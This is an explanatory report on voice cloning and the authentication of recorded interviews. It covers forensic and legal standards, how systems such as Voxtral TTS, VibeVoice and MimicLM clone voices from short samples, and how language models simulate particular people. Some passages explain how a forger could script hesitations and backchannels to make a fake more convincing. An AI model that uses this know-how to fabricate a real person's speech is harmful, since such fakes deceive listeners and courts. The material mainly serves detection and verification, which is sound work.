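# Voice and mannerism cloning and the authentication of recorded interviews

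## What it means to authenticate a recorded interview

Journalists publish recorded interviews, lawyers offer them as evidence and historians archive them. All of them have long relied on someone who knows the speaker to listen and identify the voice. Voice cloning makes this check less reliable. A voice clone is synthetic speech that sounds like a particular real person, and software makes it from a recording of that person, called a reference sample. By March 2025, cheap commercial services needed as little as 30 seconds of speech to make a convincing clone, according to *AI-Generated Voice Evidence Poses Dangers in Court* (Wexler, Barrington and colleagues, 2025).

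People who lose their speech to illness can use a voice clone to talk again in something close to their old voice. Dubbing studios can keep an actor's voice in a language the actor does not speak.

Someone checking a recorded interview can wrongly accept a fake or wrongly reject a genuine recording. *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence* (Lee, 2026) summarises the Council's guidance, which warns judges about both errors. The warning includes the "liar's dividend", the advantage a person gains when they can dismiss a genuine recording as fake because people know that fakes exist.

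*Best Practices for Digital Audio Authentication* (version 1.3, September 2018), published by the American standards group Scientific Working Group on Digital Evidence (SWGDE), defines authentication as substantiating that the asserted provenance of data is true. Provenance means the real history of a recording. Because the definition refers to asserted provenance, a forensic examiner tests a particular claim about where a recording came from, and the same file can pass under one claim and fail under another.

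### Four questions inside one

"Is this interview real?" therefore needs taking apart. It contains at least four questions:

1. Speaker: did this person speak?
2. Words: did they say these words?
3. Integrity: is the recording unaltered?
4. Context: are the date, the questions and any omissions as the publisher states them?

Suppose a radio station publishes an interview with an engineer called Ruth Hallam (an invented person) about a flood barrier she once inspected. Here are four ways the interview might have come about.

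Suppose a station has a recorded interview with a woman named Hallam, which could have been made in one of four ways. In the first, a forger types a script and software speaks both parts, using a clone of Hallam's voice for hers. In the second, Hallam really did talk to the station for forty minutes, but somebody later inserted one synthetic sentence: "We knew the north gate was cracked." The third uses no synthetic speech. The interviewer asked Hallam, "Would you live behind that barrier yourself?" and she replied, "Of course, I never thought twice about it." An editor then moved her reply to follow the question "Did you sign the inspection report without reading it?" In the fourth, Hallam has lost her voice, so she writes out her answers and authorises a clone to read them aloud.

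| Recording | Speaker | Words | Integrity | Context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wholly synthetic interview | No | No | Possibly yes | No |
| Genuine interview, one synthetic sentence | Yes | All but one sentence | No | Yes |
| Genuine answer, different question | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Authorised clone reading her own text | No | She wrote them but did not speak them | Possibly yes | Depends on the label |

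The wholly synthetic interview can pass a test of integrity if nobody has altered the file since software generated it. The moved answer can pass a detector, meaning software that scores a recording for signs of synthesis or manipulation, if the detector looks only for synthetic speech, because Hallam spoke every syllable. A friend of Hallam's who listens to the forty-minute interview will correctly say that it is her, but that doesn't establish whether the one sentence that matters is genuine.

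Whether the authorised clone is authentic depends on how the station presents it. If the station tells listeners that a clone is reading Hallam's written answers, the recording is what the station says it is. If the station presents it as a studio conversation, that description is false, even though Hallam approves of every word. According to SWGDE's broader guidance on forensic audio, most courts apply some version of a "fair and accurate representation" standard, which is relevant to some of these questions. The moved answer ought to fail under that wording, although a transcript of Hallam's words would contain no error.

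### Cloning, conversion, impressions and editing

Several techniques can produce a false interview, and a test that detects one may not detect another. Voice cloning in the narrow sense turns typed text into speech in the target's voice. In voice conversion, one person speaks the lines and software changes the voice into the target's. Hany Farid, a digital forensics researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, called these methods text-to-speech and speech-to-speech in an early 2024 Scientific American interview, *AI Audio Deepfakes Are Quickly Outpacing Detection*. Both produce a voice clone, but in a conversion the intonation comes from a human performer, so natural-sounding emphasis is poor evidence that the target was speaking.

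A human impressionist can fake a recorded interview with only a microphone. A good impression may deceive people who know the target, and it contains no synthetic speech for a detector to find.

Ordinary editing is much older than cloning software. A university course page, DSU Digital Sound Design's *Splices and Edit Detection*, sorts audio forgery into deletion (removing a stretch of time), insertion (adding new material) and mixing (laying new sound over the original). The editor can join the pieces abruptly or fade one into the other. An examiner can look for the marks of the recording heads on magnetic tape, but an editor can change the numbers that make up a digital file without leaving any physical trace.

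Most published interviews contain edits, so finding one does little to show that a recording is fake. When Farid found signs of splicing in a disputed clip, he wanted an explanation before drawing a conclusion. Someone might have cut the audio to shorten it or protect a person's identity, or assembled it from separately generated snippets.

### The parts of a voice

Listeners recognise a person by several features, and a fake may get only some of them right. The terms below distinguish these features.

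Timbre is the quality that makes a voice recognisable apart from its pitch, loudness and words. When Hallam rings her daughter and says "It's me", her daughter knows who it is, though anybody might have used those words.

Prosody is the rhythm, stress, pace and melody of speech. "You signed it" is an accusation or a plain statement when the voice falls, and a question when it rises.

A disfluency is a hesitation, filler, repetition or restart, as in "We closed the, um, the north gate first." Producers often cut disfluencies from interviews to save time.

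A backchannel is a short response a listener makes while the other person is still talking. For example, while Hallam is explaining about the gate, the interviewer murmurs "mm-hm" and she keeps talking.

A mannerism is a personal habit of delivery, wording, expression or gesture. If Hallam tends to end technical explanations with "and there you have it", that is a mannerism, and her colleagues could probably imitate it.

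Timbre is present in almost any few seconds of speech. A mannerism takes longer to identify, because a listener has to hear it in more than one setting to know it is a habit.

### Why a familiar voice counted as evidence

Under Rule 901 in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Federal Rules of Evidence* (2011), a party who offers a recording must produce enough evidence to support a finding that it is what the party claims. One accepted way is to have a witness identify the voice. The witness need not be an expert, but must have heard the person's voice at any time, live or recorded, in circumstances that connect the voice with that person. The drafters' notes compare recognising a voice to recognising a face, and so allow a witness to learn the voice after the disputed recording was made. A non-expert witness on handwriting, by contrast, must have known the handwriting before the litigation.

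Recognizing the voice in a recorded interview was usually enough to establish who was speaking and that they had said those words, because hardly anyone else could have said them in that voice. Other evidence was always needed to show whether the recording had been altered and in what context it was made. Now that voices can be cloned, other evidence is also needed to establish who spoke and what they said.

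Wexler and colleagues argue that the rule, as written, does more than permit this kind of proof. Because it lists examples of evidence that "satisfies the requirement", a judge would arguably have to admit a recording if someone familiar with the speaker's voice identified it, even when the other side had reliable forensic proof that it was fake. They propose inserting the word "may", so that such an opinion could be enough but a judge could still decide that it is not.

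The committee responsible for the federal evidence rules has so far left the text unchanged. In 2024 it conceded that authentication by familiarity with a voice might "need to be tweaked", according to Law360's *Courts' 'Wait And See' On Deepfake Rule Gets Mixed Reviews*. In May 2026 its chair wrote in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) that an amendment on deepfakes was not warranted for now because courts had seen so few deepfakes. A survey of 931 federal judges supported the decision, with only 15 having dealt with a deepfake challenge, as International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) reported. However, that figure leaves out any fake that nobody questioned.

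The committee is holding a draft, Rule 901(c), in reserve. A party who alleges that generative AI fabricated an item "in whole or in part" would first have to offer enough evidence to support a finding of fabrication. The party offering the item would then have to show that it is more likely authentic than not. Testimony from a listener who knows the voice would ordinarily not be enough because, according to the drafters' note, a person with knowledge may sincerely take a deepfake for the real thing. The words "in part" mean the draft would cover Hallam's one inserted sentence, but it would not cover the moved answer, which involved no generative AI. It is doubtful that the draft will ever become a rule. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the whole project on AI evidence.

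Experiments give some reason to doubt that people can recognise synthetic audio by ear. Three researchers at Florida State University asked 1,783 adults, including judges and lawyers, to classify 28 images, videos, audio clips and texts as authentic or AI-generated. On audio, the participants did no better than chance and tended to accept synthetic clips as genuine. Legal training gave no advantage, according to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026). Wexler and colleagues allow that a witness who has known the speaker for years might do better, but a court would need to know how much better.

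### What a checker can use in an interview

If the sound of a voice is no longer enough to prove who is speaking, a checker needs other evidence, and a full interview offers more of it than a ten-second clip. The notes to Rule 901 already describe some of this evidence. A conversation may contain facts known peculiarly to one person, its language patterns may or may not fit the supposed speaker, and the message a reply answers can help show that the reply is genuine.

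Evidence of this kind can be enough without any technical history. *Claiming deepfake was not enough to get video evidence suppressed* (Brown, 2026) describes *State v. Amyda*, in which the Iowa Supreme Court upheld the use of a video of a sexual assault although police had never recovered the device or traced the file. The victim had recognised her room, her clothing and a distinctive tattoo on the defendant's hand. The defence pointed to deepfake technology in general but had no evidence that anyone had manipulated this video. An audio interview has no visual details to recognise, but Hallam might mention a fault in the barrier that she reported to only one colleague, who can confirm it.

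Longer recordings help with authentication because mannerisms have time to recur and examiners have more signal to measure. For example, many recorders add a small constant electrical offset to the signal, and SWGDE notes that examiners can measure it more precisely in a longer recording. Farid observed in early 2024 that AI generation worked better on short snippets than on long pieces, but he was describing the tools of the time, so his observation is not a reliable guide at the end of 2026.

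Spontaneity matters because an interviewee cannot rehearse for every follow-up question. A checker can compare Hallam's answers to unexpected questions with what she knew and with how she has answered similar questions before. Those answers are more useful than her hesitations, which prove little now that software can produce them.

The interviewer can also help authenticate a recording. According to SWGDE, the ordinary way to authenticate a recording in court is for someone who took part in the conversation to listen to it and affirm that it matches their memory. Scientific analysis is used when the other side contests that testimony or no participant is available. An interviewer can say what they asked and what the editor left out, and may have kept a separate recording. But the interviewer may also be the forger, as in the case of the moved answer.

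An examiner should ideally have the original recording, which SWGDE defines as the first manifestation of the sound in a recoverable stored format. A copy converted to another format does not qualify, and an examiner who has only that copy cannot analyse the structure of the original file. SWGDE advises the examiner to ask who has held the recording since it was made, when and where the conversation took place, what the room's acoustics were like, who was present, and which device captured it, including the serial number. A signed provenance record, such as one under the C2PA standard, can preserve some of these details from the start. Even with this information, the examiner may report only that the recording is consistent with an original, that it is inconsistent with one, or that the result is inconclusive. SWGDE warns against language implying certainty, except about known alterations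 or deletions.

The guidance includes a sample case showing that a recording can have integrity and still lack context. A laboratory receives a disc with a conversation between two people. One says the recording is continuous, and the other says somebody paused the device. Data in the file identify the recorder as an Olympus WS-321M, so the examiners make test recordings on the same model, with and without a pause, and also save an edited copy from an audio editing program. The edited copy has lost the Olympus data and contains the editing program's name. The disputed file has the Olympus data, and its other measurements also match the test recordings. The examiners conclude that it is consistent with an original recording and that it contains a pause about 2.7 seconds in. According to the times stored in the file, the session lasted 36 seconds, and the recorder was paused for 32 of them.

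## How a short sample becomes a cloned voice: MimicLM and its predecessors

Some current cloning systems need only three seconds of ordinary speech, which is seven or eight words. So short a sample contains very little of a person's way of talking, so the software fills in the rest with patterns it learned from thousands of other speakers. A cloned voice can therefore have the right timbre but generic pauses, pacing and stress.

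Older systems such as DeepMind's WaveNet (2016) could not copy a new voice from a short clip, though WaveNet could speak in the voices of people in its training data. It generated the sound wave directly, one number at a time, which took 16,000 predictions for each second of audio. For VALL-E (2023), Microsoft's developers compressed speech into a much shorter series of codes and trained a model to continue the series, much as a language model continues a text. From three seconds of a stranger's speech, VALL-E could read a new sentence in roughly that person's voice. Researchers call this zero-shot cloning, because the model needs no further training on the new speaker.

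### From sound to tokens and back

In March 2026, the French company Mistral released a system of this kind, Voxtral TTS ("text-to-speech"). Its researchers explain the design in *Voxtral TTS* (2026). The design begins with a codec, a pair of neural networks, one to compress audio and one to restore it.

Digital audio is a list of numbers, in this case 24,000 per second. The first half of the codec, the encoder, reduces the list to 12.5 frames per second, of 80 milliseconds each, and describes each frame with 37 tokens, which are whole numbers from fixed ranges. One of the 37, the semantic token, has 8,192 possible values and mainly represents what the speaker is saying. The other 36 are acoustic tokens, with 21 possible values each, and represent how the speech sounds. A second of speech then takes up about 2,140 bits, compared with 384,000 if stored uncompressed at 16 bits per number.

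The semantic tokens would not line up with words on their own, so during training Mistral's researchers ran OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper on the same audio and adjusted the codec until the tokens matched Whisper's internal representation of the text.

A language model, which Mistral adapted from its small text model Ministral 3B, then receives the reference sample as tokens, followed by the script. It predicts the first semantic token of the new speech, adds it to the sequence, and predicts the next one, continuing until it produces a token that marks the end of the audio.

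The system works directly from the reference sample at the start of the sequence, without drawing up a description of the speaker. In training, the model received a reference recording, a transcript and a second recording of someone speaking that transcript, and the researchers scored it only on its predictions of the second recording. A model that did not use the reference would have predicted the wrong voice. The trained model therefore learned to carry over whatever in the reference helps to predict the second recording, which can include accent and pace as well as timbre.

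Finally, the codec's decoder turns the predicted tokens into a sound wave. To make its output sound natural, the researchers trained additional networks to tell real recordings from reconstructed ones, and adjusted the codec so that both produced similar responses in those networks. The decoder was therefore trained against a kind of detector, though not the detectors that forensic examiners use.

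### Flow matching and diffusion

The language model in Voxtral TTS predicts only one token per frame. For the 36 acoustic tokens the system uses flow matching, a method that turns random numbers into plausible data in small steps. It starts each frame with 36 random numbers. A small network looks at the current numbers, the time t (which runs from 0 to 1) and the language model's internal state for that frame, and predicts a velocity v, meaning the direction and speed in which the numbers should move. The software then takes eight steps of this form:

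x(t + 1/8) = x(t) + v × 1/8

At the end it rounds each number to the nearest of the 21 levels.

One of the 36 numbers might start at −0.5 when the right value for this voice and this sound is 0.3. In training, the correct velocity is the real value minus the random one, here 0.8. A network that had learned this perfectly would move the number by 0.1 at each step and reach 0.3 after the eighth. The software also computes a second velocity with the language model's state blanked out, then uses 1.2 times the first velocity minus 0.2 times the second. If the two velocities were 0.8 and 0.5, it would use 0.86. Exaggerating the difference between them in this way strengthens whatever is specific to this sentence in this voice.

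Mistral's researchers also tried predicting the acoustic tokens one at a time, as the language model does with semantic tokens. That took 36 steps per frame, compared with eight for flow matching, which human raters preferred, especially for its expressiveness.

*VibeVoice Technical Report* (Peng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft system that uses diffusion, a closely related method. The system generates speech as continuous numbers rather than discrete tokens, at only 7.5 frames per second. In training, the researchers add noise to the numbers for a frame of real speech, and a small network learns to predict the noise. To generate a frame, the system starts from pure noise and removes it over ten steps. A language model reads the script and the voice samples and passes its state to the small network, so the overall design resembles Mistral's.

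Both methods begin with random numbers, so the same script and sample produce a slightly different reading each time. An examiner who suspects that a particular program made a disputed file cannot expect to recreate the file by running the program again.

### Speaker similarity and word error rate

Developers usually judge a clone by two measures. Speaker similarity compares the voices. A separate network computes a speaker embedding, a list of numbers that represents whose voice it is, for the reference sample and another for the clone. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two lists:

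similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The top line multiplies the lists entry by entry and adds up the results, and the bottom line multiplies their lengths. Real embeddings have hundreds of entries, but this example uses three. If a = (1, 2, 2) and b = (2, 1, 2), the top line is 2 + 2 + 4 = 8. Each list has length 3, the square root of 1 + 4 + 4. The similarity is therefore 8/9, or about 0.89, out of a maximum of 1. A recording with the embedding (2, −2, 1) would score 0 against a.

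Word error rate checks whether the clone spoke the right words. It is the number of substituted, missing and added words divided by the number of words in the script. Suppose the script reads "We closed the north gate first" and a transcript of the clone reads "We closed a north gate". One of the script's six words is substituted and one is missing, so the rate is 2/6, or 33%.

A speech recogniser normally makes the transcript, and its own mistakes count against the clone. Peng and colleagues transcribed the same output with two recognisers and got word error rates of 1.29% and 1.95%. The measure also favours clear speech over speech that keeps the speaker's habits. If Ruth Hallam, the invented engineer, swallows the ends of her sentences, a clone that copied the habit would probably score worse than one that pronounced every word clearly.

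### Imitating style as well as timbre

Ordinary voice conversion replaces the performer's timbre but keeps their rhythm and melody. In *MimicLM*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) present a system that tries to replace those too, a task they call voice imitation. The source recording supplies the words, and the reference sample supplies the timbre and speaking style.

The most direct way to train a voice-cloning system is with sets of three recordings: a source, a reference, and a target in which the reference speaker says exactly the words of the source. Hardly any such sets exist, because different people rarely record the same sentences. Several earlier teams therefore used software to generate the target. But a model that learns to reproduce synthetic speech also learns its flaws, and it cannot be expected to sound better than the system that generated its examples.

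Feng and colleagues reversed the arrangement, using synthetic speech as the input and a real recording as the target. With two speakers, Ann and Ben, the procedure works as follows.

1. Take two neighbouring clips of Ann, in one of which she says "I am so happy", and one clip of Ben.
2. Have a text-to-speech system, CosyVoice 2.0, say "I am so happy" in Ben's voice.
3. Give MimicLM the synthetic Ben as its source and Ann's other clip as its reference, and train it to produce the clip in which Ann really said the sentence.
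4. Throw the example away if a recogniser's transcripts of the synthetic and real versions differ too much.

This data is called "pseudo-parallel" because the two recordings in each pair share the same words, but software made one of them. The team used recordings of more than 620,000 English speakers from Emilia, a public dataset. The last step removed a third of the examples and left 8.5 million, or about 18,000 hours.

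MimicLM trains on neighbouring clips from the same recording, which tend to share a mood, a topic and a microphone as well as a speaker. The "style" it learns to continue is therefore how someone was speaking at that moment. Its training doesn't require it to learn how Ann talks when she is tired, or which of her habits would recur in a different conversation.

Changing a speaker's rhythm also makes it easier to lose words. When only the timbre changes, each sound in the output occurs at the same point as in the source. When pauses move and syllables stretch, the two no longer line up. MimicLM compensates by generating the words as text alongside the audio. It predicts five text tokens, then 25 audio tokens, which is one second of sound, and repeats the pattern. A second of speech normally corresponds to about three text tokens, so the text runs ahead of the audio and the model generates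 each word as text before generating its sound.

In a smaller experiment with 840,000 examples, Feng and colleagues tested the two ideas separately and together. Interleaving text and audio lowered the word error rate from 18.25% to 15.34%. Real targets raised it to 20.69% but slightly improved similarity and naturalness. With both changes the error rate was 18.64%, so interleaving offset most of the increase caused by real targets.

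Another drawback was that MimicLM had been trained only on synthetic source speech, whereas a user would give it a real performance. On a test set built to measure the effect of this difference, the fully trained model got 4.30% of words wrong with synthetic sources and 15.80% with real ones. The researchers then had it produce eight versions of each of 150,000 conversions from real speech, ranked them automatically, and trained it to prefer the better ones. They write that this "effectively" bridges the gap, but it only narrowed it from 11.5 percentage points to about 10.2, with error rates of 13.81% on real sources and 3.63% on synthetic ones.

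### How MimicLM compares

The main test used short English clips from Common Voice, a public collection of volunteers' recordings. The researchers compared MimicLM with six systems that change only timbre and two that also transfer style, Vevo and SeedVC v2. The table includes SeedVC, the timbre-only system with the highest similarity score. The naturalness score is a program's prediction of how listeners would rate the speech out of five.

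| System | Transfers | Word error rate | Speaker similarity | Accent similarity | Predicted naturalness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeedVC | Timbre | 3.25% | 0.587 | 0.684 | 2.79 |
| SeedVC v2 | Timbre and style | 6.32% | 0.553 | 0.653 | 2.94 |
| Vevo | Timbre and style | 9.10% | 0.652 | 0.727 | 2.83 |
| MimicLM | Timbre and style | 8.25% | 0.601 | 0.699 | 3.22 |

MimicLM leads only on naturalness in the automatic scores, but human listeners rated it more favorably. Ten trained raters heard conversions of 20 pairs of clips and gave MimicLM 4.71 out of 5 for naturalness, against 3.85 for Vevo. They also judged its voices closer to the reference speaker, 4.62 against 4.32, although Vevo has the higher automatic similarity score. The two were about level on accent, and Vevo was ahead on emotion, 4.23 to 3.94. Twenty pairs is a small sample, but the disagreement over similarity suggests that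 a difference of 0.05 in the automatic score need not match what people hear.

Imitating style in this sense does not take the resources of a large company. The language model has half a billion parameters, the main training ran on eight graphics processors, and the system can work from a three-second reference recording.

### What a high similarity score leaves out

A high similarity score is not good evidence that software has captured how a person speaks. In the table, SeedVC scores 0.587 even though it keeps the performer's rhythm, stress and pauses instead of copying the reference speaker's. MimicLM, which is designed to copy all of these, scores 0.601. SeedVC v2 is also designed to copy them, but it scores lower than the original SeedVC. Vevo's 0.652 may reflect better imitation of style or just a better match of timbre, and the score doesn't show which.

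The embedding is meant to identify the same person across different recordings, whatever they are saying and whatever their mood, so a useful embedding changes little when someone speaks faster or pauses more. But a checker interested in mannerisms would want to compare speaking rate and pauses.

Other scores provide little evidence about mannerisms. Feng and colleagues also computed emotion similarity, but every system they compared scored between 0.909 and 0.926, including those that transfer no style. Their human raters scored accent and emotion but were not asked about hesitations or recurring habits, which would have been hard to judge from clips of a few seconds. None of these measures covers habits of wording. A clone will say Hallam's "and there you have it" only if someone writes it into the script or the performer says it.

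Readers also cannot compare similarity scores from different tests. CosyVoice 2.0 scored 0.652 for reading English text in Peng and colleagues' results, and 0.539 for converting English speech in Feng and colleagues' results. There is no particular score above which two voices count as the same.

### Seconds of speech or hours of it

A short reference sample is part of the model's input and does not change the model. In fine-tuning, developers instead continue the model's training on recordings of one person, which changes its internal settings. This takes more material and more computing, but it can use evidence that a short clip lacks. In a few hours of interviews, a person may joke, lose patience, answer reluctantly and mispronounce the same word a dozen times. A model trained on all of this may learn how the person's delivery changes with the situation, while a model given a three-second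 sample can only extend the delivery in that sample.

Mistral's descriptions of its products illustrate the difference. In *Text to Speech*, its documentation for Voxtral TTS, Mistral advertises cloning from as little as two or three seconds of audio, "capturing emotion, speaking style, and accent", and adds that the output follows the sample's intonation and rhythm. A cheerful clip will therefore tend to produce a cheerful clone, whose style reflects that particular clip at least as much as the person.

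In October 2026 Mistral launched a successor, Voxtral 3. Some coverage of it cites a figure of 30 minutes of audio, which applies only to Pro Voice, a feature for professional customers who find basic cloning insufficient. According to Mistral's launch announcement, *Voxtral 3*, Pro Voice uses that much audio to reproduce a speaker's distinctive character, emotional range and speaking style across languages. The French technology site Le Recul's *Voxtral 3* (2026) also ties the figure to Pro Voice. Ordinary cloning remains a separate option. Mistral's *Audio Voices*, a reference page for programmers, lists two kinds of cloned voice, "ivc" and "pvc", probably short for instant and professional voice cloning.

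Mistral already sold voice cloning from three seconds of audio, but it asks for several hundred times as much when the customer wants to capture a person's character. That is reasonable evidence that the short sample misses something, at least in Mistral's judgement. It is weaker evidence that half an hour is enough, because the claim about character comes from a product announcement that reports no test of whether the clone reproduces the person's habits correctly.

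Half an hour is not much for anyone who speaks in public. A minister or a podcast host has hundreds of hours online. Even Hallam's single forty-minute interview, with the interviewer's questions removed, might come close. A checker would also naturally use published interviews to learn how a person talks, so a forger and a checker may be working from the same recordings. Unpublished material, such as an interviewer's unedited tapes, is more useful for comparison because a clone is less likely to have been trained on it.

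The emotion in a clone need not come from the sample either. Voxtral 3 users can direct a cloned voice with 34 emotion tags and two pace tags, according to Mistral's product documentation, *Voice*. A calm interview could supply the voice for an angry outburst that never took place, so anger that sounds right for the words is poor evidence that the person felt it.

### How long a fake can run

The difficulty with long recordings that Farid observed in early 2024 comes largely from the limit on how many tokens a model can handle at once. MimicLM uses 25 audio tokens per second, and its developers trained it on sequences of at most 2,560 tokens. Each sequence has to hold the reference, the source and the result, which leaves enough room for sentences but not for an interview. Voxtral TTS generates up to two minutes of audio at a time, according to Mistral's launch page, *Voxtral TTS*, and the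 company's online service joins segments to make recordings of any length.

Microsoft designed VibeVoice for long conversations. Given a voice sample for each speaker, it can produce up to 90 minutes of speech with as many as four speakers in a single pass. Its low frame rate makes this possible. At 7.5 frames per second, 90 minutes of speech takes 40,500 tokens. Peng and colleagues estimate that speech takes about two tokens for each token of text, so the script adds roughly 20,000, and the total fits within the model's limit of 65,536. At MimicLM's frame rate, the speech alone would take 135,000 tokens.

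In a test of VibeVoice, 24 people rated eight long conversations from each of six systems, listening for about six hours each. The larger VibeVoice model averaged 3.71 out of 5 for realism, compared with 3.55 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3.34 for a preview of ElevenLabs' v3. The raters heard no real conversations for comparison, so the scores show which synthetic system they found most lifelike, but not whether any would pass as a genuine interview. Speaker similarity on this test was 0.692 for the larger model and 0.548 for the smaller one.

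VibeVoice spoke only English and Chinese reliably, produced no background noise, and could not make two people talk at once. An interviewer in a VibeVoice conversation therefore never murmurs "mm-hm" while the guest is speaking. But overlap is not a reliable test of authenticity, because many genuine interviews have little of it after editing, and anyone with an audio editor can lay one voice over another. Later work on long dialogue includes *ZipL-Dialog* (2026), which uses flow matching.

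Microsoft published the text-to-speech code for VibeVoice on 25 August 2025 and took it down on 5 September. The company explained on its project page, *VibeVoice* (2025), that it had found people using the code in ways "inconsistent with the stated intent". The removal did not affect copies that people had already downloaded. In December Microsoft released a smaller real-time model that can speak for about ten minutes.

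Mistral has become more restrictive too. Anyone can download the March version of Voxtral TTS, but its licence forbids commercial use. *Mistral's new voice model stays on Mistral's servers* (Bartlett, 2026) reports that for Voxtral 3 there is "nothing on Hugging Face to download", referring to the main public library of AI models. Mistral's terms prohibit cloning a voice without explicit consent. A company that runs a model on its own servers can at least keep records and close accounts, which it can't do for a copy on somebody's own computer.

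Cost is no obstacle on either route. Le Recul lists Voxtral 3's speech generation at $13 per million characters. An hour of talk is around 9,000 words, or about 50,000 characters, so generating the speech for an hour-long interview would cost about 65 cents.

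## Imitating conversational habits: Gemini 3.8 and language models that copy a person

To fake an interview with Ruth Hallam, a forger has to work out both what she would say when asked whether she read the inspection report before signing it and how she would say it. Language models can supply the words and speech systems can deliver them. Researchers have mostly tested the two separately, and success at one is weak evidence of success at the other. A fake can sound like Hallam but give an answer her colleagues would find absurd, or have exactly the right words but the cadence of a newsreader.

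### Performing a script

On 23 September 2026 Google released two speech models, Gemini 3.8 Flash TTS and the cheaper Flash-Lite TTS. Google's announcement, *Gemini 3.8 text-to-speech says hello* (Rechis and Cowen, 2026), calls them its "most expressive audio models yet". *Gemini 3.8 TTS can design voices from prompts and clone them* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Flash TTS can clone a voice from 30 seconds of audio after a consent check, and that Google watermarks the output.

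Google's developer documentation, *Text-to-speech generation (TTS)*, explains how users direct a performance. The user writes a transcript, which the model reads word for word. A style note such as "muttering" or "speaking rapidly" applies to a whole turn. A tag inside the text produces a sound at that point, and the recommended tags include laughs, chuckles, sighs, gasps, coughs, throat-clearing, breaths and pauses of two lengths. Capital letters stress a word. The user types fillers directly, without a tag. Google advises writing disfluencies into the script for naturalness and gives the example "Oh uh yeah I think... hm, so that's interesting".

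In a two-speaker script, the user can also place one person's reaction, such as "oh really?", inside the other person's turn. The model then speaks it as a backchannel, without starting a new turn. If the user inserts several reactions in a row, the two speakers talk at once. Microsoft's VibeVoice could not produce overlapping speech a year earlier.

However, a single request can generate two speakers only in Google's prebuilt voices. To use a cloned voice in a dialogue, the user has to generate each speaker's turns separately and join the audio. An "mm-hm" in Hallam's cloned voice can therefore be heard under the interviewer's question only if somebody mixes it in afterwards. The models also accept only text as input, so the clone's answer cannot reflect the interviewer's tone unless the user describes how it should sound, for example by directing the clone to sound stung after a sharp question.

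These limits apply to only one product. VibeVoice can clone several speakers in one pass, so a smooth exchange between two familiar voices does not prove that a conversation took place.

Google also warns against long character descriptions, the most common cause of "voice drift", in which the voice stops sounding like the same person from one turn to the next. The company recommends relying on the voice sample and keeping the style note short or empty. A page of notes on how Hallam talks would therefore be a poor way to make the model talk like her.

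Product rankings do not establish whether a clone has a person's habits. Keverenge (2026) reports in *Gemini can now clone your voice and perform scripts like an actor* that Flash TTS came first overall on Hume AI's voice design benchmark, although ElevenLabs scored higher for human-like variation. Voice design means inventing a voice from a written description, so there is no real speaker to compare it with.

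### Where this person says "um"

Gemini 3.8 reads its script word for word, so it says "um" wherever the person or language model that wrote the script put one.

Suppose Hallam says "um" 20 times in her forty-minute interview, and 18 of those come just before a figure, as in "about, um, eleven metres". She hardly ever hesitates over a name. A forger who scatters 20 "ums" evenly through a script matches how often she says it but not where. "I spoke to, um, David" might sound odd to someone who has worked with her for years, though a stranger wouldn't notice.

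Laughter raises the same problem, because some people laugh at their own mistakes and others to soften a criticism. If Hallam never laughs in the reference sample, the model also has to generate the sound of the laugh without an example.

In voice conversion, a human performer supplies the hesitations, and one who knows the target well may put them in the right places. Software that writes its own script would have to learn where hesitations go from transcripts that include them, and many transcripts leave them out. *InterviewSim* (Li, Narayanan Venkit and colleagues, 2026) assembled 23,536 interviews with 1,000 public figures, one of the largest collections for this kind of research. Its software kept the hesitations while identifying the speakers, but deleted them when it split the interviews into question-and-answer pairs. The collection can therefore show what these people tend to say,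 but not where they hesitate.

### Predicting a person's answers

Park, Zou and colleagues built the best-known simulation of particular people from interviews with 1,052 Americans (*Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, 2024). An AI interviewer talked with each participant for about two hours, asking for their life story and their views on current issues and following up on their answers. The transcripts averaged 6,491 words. To simulate a participant, the researchers gave a language model that person's whole transcript and told it to imitate them.

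The model then predicted the participant's answers to 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and behaviour. These questions had 3.7 answer options on average, so random guessing would have been right 27% of the time. The model also predicted the participant's scores on a personality questionnaire, choices in five economic games and responses in five psychology experiments.

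People do not always agree with themselves, so the researchers had the participants take the survey again two weeks later. The participants repeated 81.25% of their earlier answers, and the simulations matched 68.85%. Normalised accuracy is the second figure as a share of the first:

68.85 / 81.25 = 0.85

The study's headline figure of 85% is this ratio, the normalised accuracy. The simulations got about 69% of answers right. Simulations given only a participant's age, gender, race and political ideology had a normalised accuracy of 71%, so the two-hour interview added 14 points. In the economic games, the interview did not significantly reduce error.

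All these predictions were choices between fixed options or numbers on a scale. A simulated Hallam who ticks "somewhat agree" doesn't show how the real Hallam would phrase her agreement. The researchers also had a language model reduce the transcripts to bullet points that kept the facts but dropped the participants' way of speaking. Normalised accuracy fell only to 0.83, which suggests that almost all the predictive power came from what people had said about themselves and little from their phrasing.

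The researchers later revised the study using Claude Opus 5.5, a much newer model. Given only the interviews, the model matched 69.4% of survey answers, close to the original result. Adding the participants' answers to other surveys raised accuracy by about three percentage points.

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) got a more discouraging result in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. A digital twin, in this field, is a language model that stands in for one real person. They built each twin from one person's answers to more than 500 questions. They then ran 19 new studies with the same people and their twins, on subjects such as hiring algorithms and sharing misinformation, and compared the two on 164 outcomes. They defined accuracy as 1 minus the ratio of the average error to the range of the scale. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 1 −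 1/6, or 0.83.

| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with the person's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers, without a model | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Digital twins given hundreds of a person's answers were not statistically significantly more accurate than twins given only 14 demographic facts; the difference was 0.002. The extra information did improve the correlation, which measures whether people who scored higher than others on a question also had twins who scored higher, but at 0.197 it was still weak.

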